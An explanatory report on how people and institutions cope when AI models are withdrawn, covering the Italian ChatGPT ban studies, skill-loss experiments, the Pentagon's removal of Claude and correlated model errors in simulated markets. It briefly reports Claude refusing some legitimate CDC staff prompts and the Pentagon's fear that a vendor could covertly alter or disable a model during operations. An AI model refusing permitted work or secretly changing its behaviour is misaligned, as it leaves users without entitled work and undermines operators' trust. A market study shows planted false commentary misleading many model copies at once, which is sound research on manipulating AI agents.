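The longest interruption that researchers have studied closely dates from spring 2023. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March, and Italian users regained access on 28 April. ChatGPT was then four months old. It answered questions in a chat window but didn't work through software projects on its own, which coding agents now do.

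In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban, then returned to normal. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found more use of tools for getting round internet blocks, and suggested that setting these up had taken some of the missing time. But releases were rare, at about 2.4 per 100 users a day, and there was no clear change in broader measures of activity.

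Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 users over four working days on each side of the ban, added Spain to the comparison, and found no general fall. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to record some output during the first two business days, and the quality of their work improved. One explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong programming answers at the time, so beginners who lost access may have avoided some bad advice. In a test that the paper cites, 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users missed the errors 39% of the time.

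Bonabi and colleagues studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and that ChatGPT raised productivity most for the least experienced. This seems to contradict the finding that beginners did better without it. Part of the difference may come from what the two teams counted. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues added up each week's actions, and a beginner could be active on more days but finish less. The longer study could also detect delays in projects that take weeks.

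Developers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, along with newer chatbots, and many probably reached ChatGPT through another country. The estimates therefore measure the effect of losing one product among several, and are very weak evidence of what a four-week ban on coding agents would do today.

### A withdrawn model with a close substitute

A more recent withdrawal shows how much a good substitute matters. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which had been available for three days. Customers regained access on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used an older model, Opus 4.8, but never Fable 5.

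Fable 5 users switched to other models within a day of its suspension. During the suspension, about three quarters of their proposed code changes named Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test. The share of their proposals accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, and the uncertainty interval (−1.4 to +4.3) includes zero. They opened about 5 proposals a day during the suspension, slightly more than before Fable 5's release. After Fable 5 came back, only 27% of their proposals named it.

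The acceptance rate is a crude measure here, because projects were already accepting more than 90% of these developers' proposals. In a sample that Hua checked, the developers had approved 95% of the accepted proposals themselves. A better model could have saved hours of work or produced cleaner code without raising the acceptance rate. Three days is also too short a time to come to depend on a model. The episode does show that people can replace a model almost at once if the next best one runs in the same software and comes from the same provider. An institution that has to remove a provider altogether, as the Pentagon did with Claude, faces a harder change.

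### When a model teaches and when it replaces skill

People can also fall back on what they know, including what they learned from the model. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality. Those who had used it for several months kept their faster pace during outages, so some of the gain evidently came from skills they had learned. Wu compares this result with the blockchain findings.

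This is the best evidence that heavy use of a model needn't make people helpless without it. Support work may be an unusually good case, because the same complaints recur and an agent who sees a good reply has a chance to reuse it from memory. But in a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an assistant helped the weaker support agents most, while the best ones resolved fewer problems and received worse ratings from customers. The experiment didn't test whether anyone's unaided skill changed in the long run.

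Randomised experiments measure this more directly by giving some people a model, taking it away and then testing everyone without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had an assistant that already had the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used it solved 57%, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

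The experiment probably overestimated that gap because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those in the other group who had copied the answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an ability test at the start, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

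How people had used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The 61% who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference, although the groups had scored about the same at the start. Part of the harm may be missed practice, since the comparison group had just worked through 11 problems on its own. The whole session took about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for a correct answer.

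Results from schools follow a similar pattern over a longer period. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes one with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. A plain GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their marks by 17% in a later exam taken without AI. Liu and colleagues report that a version of the tutor designed to guide students did less harm. The review also covers a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed their attempts and gave advice. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures, enough to move an average person ahead of about five in six peers.

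Two studies from August 2026 found different results for how people perform without an assistant after using one. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had done a task with an assistant did no worse afterwards without it, and the less educated did slightly better. The later questions were about the same task, though, so they may have tested memory of the answer more than skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people who ask for help may be slower to begin with, and this comparison doesn't account for that.

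The evidence from Italy also suggests that developers were using ChatGPT to learn. According to Bonabi and colleagues, the rate at which developers took up new programming languages fell by 8.4% during the ban. However, the measure counts the languages that appear in a person's projects, and someone can publish a project that ChatGPT wrote in a language they don't understand.

The most likely explanation is that people learn from using a model when they still do the part of the job they would have to do without it, and rely on it instead of their own skill when it does that part for them. The results for the support agents and the students in the mathematics trial fit this explanation well, but it generalises from a few kinds of task. Most of these experiments tested people minutes after they lost access to the model, so they don't show whether staff could manage without one after two years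 of daily use.

### Four days without a model

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days in a row. This can show what a working day is like without a model, which experiments on fractions can't. The researchers recruited 11 people and excluded one who didn't follow the rules. Six of the remaining ten were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. The researchers asked participants to write at least five diary entries a day, each when they felt the urge to use a model, and interviewed each of them for about an hour afterwards.

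Participants stopped doing some tasks when they had no model. They put work off until the study was over, gave up on organising information or accepted a lower standard. One graduate student, for example, decided that her emails to her professor didn't need perfect English. Participants found searching the web laborious, and many were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they didn't want to be a burden, though two who did ask found people more useful than the model. Participants also often underestimated how long their work would take without a model. This is another reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much they rely on one.

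The participants noticed benefits too. Several understood their work better because they had to follow each step of the reasoning, and felt the result was really theirs. All ten said that using models had got in the way of learning skills. The developer called himself someone "who can't even catch a bug". One student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week.

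The study can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers chose people who already depended on models, told them in advance what would happen and had no comparison group. The 200 diary entries are exactly the minimum they had asked for, so the total doesn't show how often people wanted a model. The diaries do record small substitutions and omissions that a count of code releases or share trades would miss.

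### Developers who won't work without AI

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a study in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and tasks took 19% longer with it. In August 2025, METR began a second study with newer tools and more people, but METR (2026) reports that the results are unreliable, largely because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

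The second study covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. A growing number of people refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

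Studies can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight take nine hours each and two take one hour each, so AI saves 26% of the total time. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the study because doing them by hand would be miserable, the measured saving is 10%. METR's raw figures were savings of 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, both with intervals that include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger.

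Unwillingness to work without AI is weaker evidence of dependence than inability. One participant compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests reluctance rather than inability. METR paid $150 an hour in the first study and $50 in the second, so some of those who refused might have accepted the old rate. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, most of it from before these tools existed, so they could presumably have done the work without AI. Newer programmers who refuse may be unable to do so.

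METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects even more of them would refuse to take part.

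## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Programmers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 switched to another model within a day. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, needed at least seven months to stop using Claude altogether. Its staff and contractors had built the model into intelligence and targeting software on classified networks, and they had to replace it during a war. The department was removing Claude because it had failed to agree with Anthropic on what the military could use the model for, not because the model had broken down.

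### What the military used Claude for

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified projects, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Military Times.

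Its best-known use was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analysts use to sort through intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. Maven passed data to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for commanders, according to a BBC report summarised in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Capital Brief cites the Washington Post's reporting that Maven was ranking targets in real time for the US campaign in Iran. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. Staff also used Claude to search large datasets and Claude Code to write software, so the department depended on Anthropic to both build and run its systems.

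Anthropic had less control over these copies of Claude than over its commercial service. It gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once deployed. To change the model, Anthropic had to supply a new one, which the department and outside cloud companies tested before use. The department therefore had some of the protection against a sudden cut-off that an open-weight model gives, but it still needed Anthropic for newer versions.

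### The terms each side wanted

Anthropic's usage policy for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers chatbots to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

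Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The company told the court that giving up its limits on these uses would erode the purpose its founders had created it for. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

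The department saw the dispute as a question of who commands the military. It would not allow a vendor to "insert itself into the chain of command", according to a statement in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the military would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He later made a more practical argument on CNBC, as Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Many of the department's suppliers develop weapons, he said, so a model they can't use for that work is a risk to the supply chain.

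Michael had gone further in a memo of 2 March 2026, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later backed away from the idea that Anthropic had secret access to models already in use. It argued instead that the company might quietly alter a future model before delivering it. Testing might miss such a change in any provider's model, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than its rivals. Its case against Anthropic in particular rested on its distrust of the company.

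A supplier's safeguards can interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone had caused it on purpose.

### Two orders and a deadline

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. The law he later cited lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary could use the supplier's products to sabotage or spy on them. Although the designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, Hegseth also raised the possibility of treating it as essential and using the Defense Production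 Act to make Anthropic supply it without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months. Hegseth ordered the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months, to allow a "seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service". The attack on Iran began the next day.

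Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Negotiations had not quite ended, and the next day Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

The administration expected little difficulty. Trump wrote of Claude, "We don't need it", and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from.

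### How the removal went

Civilian agencies blocked Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, cut off access on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department was still asking its staff to find out what depended on Claude. The court's order doesn't record what work stopped because of the blocks.

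The military's progress in removing Claude was uneven. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products being used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

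A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, and that the hard part is rewiring everything around it. Two people told Reuters that Maven contained many prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Since models can handle the same prompt differently, someone has to check each workflow. In a hypothetical case where installing the new model takes an afternoon but each of 120 workflows takes one engineer three days to check, four engineers would need 90 working days, or more than four months, to check them all.

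Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Contractors were considering removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

The courts gave them more reason to wait. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the orders, though it left the department free to change suppliers lawfully. The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 8 April the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even an office that did not prefer Claude might have hesitated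 to rebuild its software before the courts settled the matter.

The seven months are therefore a poor measure of how long the technical work takes. An institution whose staff wanted to stop using Claude might have finished sooner. But few institutions have the Pentagon's money or its ability to hurry suppliers, so others might have needed longer.

### When the use ended

The work was unfinished when the deadline passed. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of it had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier.

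Michael did not explain what the 90% measured, which could be users, systems or the volume of requests. If it was a share of the work, the department had done that much in the 189 days since the memo of 5 March. At the same average pace, the rest would have taken 21 more days, until 1 October, which fits his forecast. But offices usually leave the most difficult systems until last, so the remaining work would probably have gone more slowly.

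In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). TVN24 reports that, according to the BBC's sources, Claude was still being used the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and had supported operations against Iran. If they and Michael are both right, the last uses were mostly outside Maven. Either way, the department was at least a month late, and the BBC found no explanation for the delay.

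"Ceased" may also be too strong. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic prohibits. His answer did not rule out other uses. He had earlier treated Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills, as a separate matter. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, started using Mythos in April. The BBC's sources also said that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

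Claude's slow removal fits the hypothesis that reliance makes a model harder to withdraw. The department called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" but kept using its model in a war. Rita Lin, the California judge, reasoned, however, that officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating with the company or sought its help with Mythos. Continued use is good evidence of dependence only if the officials believed their own warning. There is no public report of Claude sabotaging or failing an operation during those months.

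### What the removal cost

Accounts differ on how the replacements compare with Claude. One contractor told Reuters in the spring that Claude was "the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The contractor was anonymous, and Michael was defending his own policy. Both may have been right, since the models had changed in the meantime. Neither the department nor its suppliers have published a test comparing the models on the same military tasks.

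Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on features missing from GenAI.mil, which had no programming interface, couldn't run the official's own agents and had no access to email. Claude would probably have been much less useful on GenAI.mil too.

Replacing Claude also took labour, though nobody has published a figure for the hours or the money. An official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets in Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through data. Contractors had to work out where they relied on Anthropic and report it to the department. Their trade associations complained to the California court that contractors had no clear guidance on products that already contained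 work done with Claude's help. It is unclear whether a ban on the model covers code it has already written.

The largest estimate is for certification, the process of approving a new system for military use. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If every replacement had taken that long and the department had kept to its deadline, it would have had no approved system for six to twelve months. It finished in about seven months. It may have sped up approvals or used systems that were already approved, but there is no public account of how it did so. Saunders's estimate was a forecast, though it is easier to assess than the anonymous accounts because he gave his name.

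Michael's 90% figure is the closest thing to a published measurement, but it measures progress rather than the extra work the removal caused. The evidence of that work comes almost entirely from unnamed people, many of whom disliked the order. Their accounts are plausible and broadly agree, so the losses were probably real, but the accounts don't show whether they were large for an organisation of the Pentagon's size.

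### Who may cut off whom

The two designations rested on different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing non-military business with Anthropic. But it accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

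The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling against the wider ban still stands.

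On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that companies can't keep promises to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

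Neither ruling requires Anthropic to drop its limits. Anthropic can still refuse the Pentagon's terms, though it may lose both the Pentagon and the Pentagon's contractors as customers. Whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude remains untested.

### Losing a model that still works

A customer can lose a model through a supplier's restrictions or through its own ban, even if the model still works. Under the restrictions, the Pentagon would have lost two uses of Claude. Hegseth's ban covered every use, including document searches and coding, which neither side had objected to. A customer may have months to prepare for this kind of loss, whereas users of Claude and Grok had no warning of the outages on 3 September. But the model may never come back, so a substitute has to take over every task permanently.

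Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. By then the department had added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026) describes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The two models became available on 31 August, the day before the removal deadline. They gave staff a choice of three suppliers but did not themselves replace Claude on the classified networks, because GenAI.mil handles unclassified work and had never offered Claude.

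Having several suppliers offers less protection if they all impose similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts with the department also prohibit the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. They rule out high-stakes automated decisions as well. On paper, the department replaced Claude with a model that has much the same restrictions. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement in an internal memo as "safety theater", which suggests that he thought its limits would restrict the military less than Anthropic's. If he was wrong, the Pentagon could have the same dispute with OpenAI.

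## Shared errors among models in simulated markets

Models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes. If several models misread a company's accounts in the same way, everyone who asks them about that company gets the same wrong answer. The services are still running normally, so no incident appears on their status pages.

Algorithmic monoculture is reliance on one algorithm, or on several that behave alike. The term comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs. Much of the recent work concerns financial markets, because researchers can set an asset's true value in a simulation and measure how far the price strays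 from it.

### A better tool that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that reliance on the same algorithm can do harm in ordinary conditions, even without a shock comparable to a disease striking a farm's only crop. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

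Suppose, as an invented example, that three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each firm's recruiters rank them correctly half the time and at random otherwise. The algorithm gets the ranking right 53% of the time and is also random otherwise. A firm's average hire is then worth:

| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 127.1 | 126.2 |
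| Firm uses the algorithm | 129.5 | 126.5 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both adopt it, each gets 126.5, less than the 127.1 each would get if both kept their recruiters. When the firms share a ranking, the one that chooses second has to take the second name on a list that may be wrong, whereas a separate ranking would give it another chance to spot a good candidate the first firm missed.

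Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

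The theorem doesn't show that real algorithms fall in the harmful range. In the example, the loss is under 0.5%, and it disappears once the algorithm is right more than about 54% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The paper leaves the question open for Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model. Every employer may also reject the same applicant because of one mistake, a separate harm that averages over all hires hide.

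### Why more models don't remove a shared error

One precaution is to ask several models and average their answers. This works well if their errors are independent, because estimates that are too high tend to offset those that are too low, but much less well if the models tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose *N* models estimate the value of a share. Each model's error has variance *s*², the average squared size of its random error, and *r* is the correlation between any two models' errors. The variance of the sum of the errors has *N* terms of *s*², one for each model, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *r* × *s*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

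variance of the average error = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

If *s*² is 100 and there are ten models, the variance is 10 when *r* is 0 and 37 when *r* is 0.3. Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below *r* × *s*², which is 30 when *r* is 0.3. Increasing the number of models from ten to a thousand would then reduce the variance only from 37 to 30.07.

The same formula gives the number of independent models that would do as well as *N* correlated ones, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.3, ten models do as well as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above about 3.3. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a measurement in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market did as well as about 1.4 independent ones. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.7.

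The formula covers only random errors. An error that adds 5 to every model's valuation of the share also adds 5 to the average, no matter how many models there are or how correlated their random errors are.

### Language models as traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) test these ideas most fully in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They first measured how similarly seven language models traded. Each model responded to 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged each model's five responses per scenario and removed the part of its trading explained by its response to the price gap. They then measured how closely the remainder matched between each of the 21 pairs of models.

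Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability were more closely correlated. Average capability and a shared company together explained 48% to 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test, but sharing a company made no clear difference. According to Ross and colleagues, two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Averaging any number of the models would leave about half of a single model's variance, roughly the same as averaging two independent models.

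The finding about companies is less certain than it sounds. The list has two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. The 21 pairs are also not independent evidence, since each model appears in six of them. The part of the trading that matched isn't necessarily error, because it includes sensible responses to price trends and analysts' opinions. Capable models might agree more just because they interpret the same evidence with less random variation.

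The researchers then built a market for a single asset with 100 rounds of trading. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. In each simulation, some traders were copies of one language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the rest were "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The language models saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise signal of the true value. A simulated market maker quoted prices for buying and selling, and the market price moved with the balance of orders:

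new price = old price + *δ* × (units bought − units sold)/number of traders

Here *δ* sets how strongly orders move the price. The main measure was tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

With honest information, the language models improved the market. Tracking error fell steadily as they replaced noise traders, reaching about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet when they made up the whole market. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong. Agreement between traders helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

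Ross and colleagues next gave every language model eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the other, all eight claimed that the value signal was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. If the true value has risen to 120 and the price is still 100, a trader that trusts the signal buys, but one that believes the signal is 25% too high estimates the value at 96 and sells.

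The mixed comments did little damage, and every order still moved the price towards the true value. The false comments raised tracking error to between five and seven times that of a market of only noise traders, and only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's went in the right direction. The damage grew with the language models' share of the market.

That result shows that a false source can mislead many copies of a model together. Each market contained only one kind of model, so the result doesn't show that correlation between different companies' models makes this worse. The size of the error also depends partly on how false the commentary was, and commentary that put the signal only 5% too high would presumably have caused a much smaller error. Three models are too few to establish that more capable ones do more harm, and none of the three was among the strongest available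 in September 2026.

Other simulations suggest that behaviour depends a lot on the models and their instructions. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreated a classic laboratory market with six traders and 50 periods, and some of its markets mixed different models. Some of the models it tested formed speculative bubbles, although it cites earlier work in which older models produced fewer price bubbles than people. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models reproduced well-known human investing biases, and changing their instructions could alter these patterns. It is still unknown whether this also works in markets with human traders.

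### Which differences between models help

If models from different companies can make the same mistakes, customers need a better way to choose a second model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested two ways of measuring how much models differ, using about 190,000 answers they collected from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. One measure compared the meaning of the answers. The other used a file-compression program to look for shared patterns in how the models wrote.

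Compression works by finding repetition. If two texts share patterns, a program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs alone. The distance between texts *x* and *y* is

[*C*(*xy*) − smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)] / larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

where *C* is the compressed size. Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they take up 150 bytes together, the distance is 0.42, and if they take up 210, it is 0.92. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the order of the bytes in each answer and repeated the calculation. This let them remove the part of the distance that came only from which characters the models used.

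The researchers then gave the models questions from ten unrelated tests and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer, beyond what chance would produce. Pairs whose writing patterns differed more shared fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for ability and differences in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten tests, though clearly so on only four. Differences in meaning alone were almost no help in predicting shared errors, so two models can give answers that seem quite different and still make the same mistakes.

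The measure predicts shared failures only modestly. Shared failures exceeded chance by about half as much among the most different fifth of pairs as among the most similar fifth. Without the correction for scrambled text, greater distance was associated with slightly more shared failures, so the result depends heavily on that correction. Tieman and Markou studied existing pairs and didn't test whether a group of models chosen using this measure makes fewer shared mistakes. A firm looking for a backup model would do better to test candidates on its own past cases and count how often they make the same mistake.

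### Advisers that sell at the same time

Diverse models may not be enough to prevent shared errors if the software around them follows the same rules. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI advisers that manage many clients' savings. The simulated market used real share returns for 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. Each adviser formed a view of the companies, chose a portfolio, checked its risk and traded. The advisers were simple programs, not language models, but Kohli used Ross and colleagues' estimate to set how similar their views were.

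In daily risk checks, half of the advisers reduced their clients' holdings when the market became more volatile, and about 30% halved a client's exposure after a loss of more than 15%. Rules like these protect a single client, but when thousands of advisers follow them at once, their selling lowers prices and may trigger more selling. The crash of October 1987 is a precedent. At the time, investors had $60–90 billion managed under formulas that sold shares as prices fell.

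Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the advisers' own trading pushed the market down by at least 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as those caused by automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days.

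Replacing one dominant model provider with ten equal ones had almost no effect. The advisers' views mostly moved money from one company's shares to another's, so shared views caused crowding in individual shares. The risk rules made advisers sell everything at once. Spreading out that selling worked much better:

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% (±5) |
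| More personalised advice | +3% to +6% |
| Random variation added to advisers' views | 0% to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Risk rules that differ between advisers | −52% |
| A limit on advisers' trading on heavy days | −27% to −59% |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it cut the worst falls by 59–70% in all 14 versions of the model Kohli tried. Adding the largest amount of random variation cost clients more than 2% a year.

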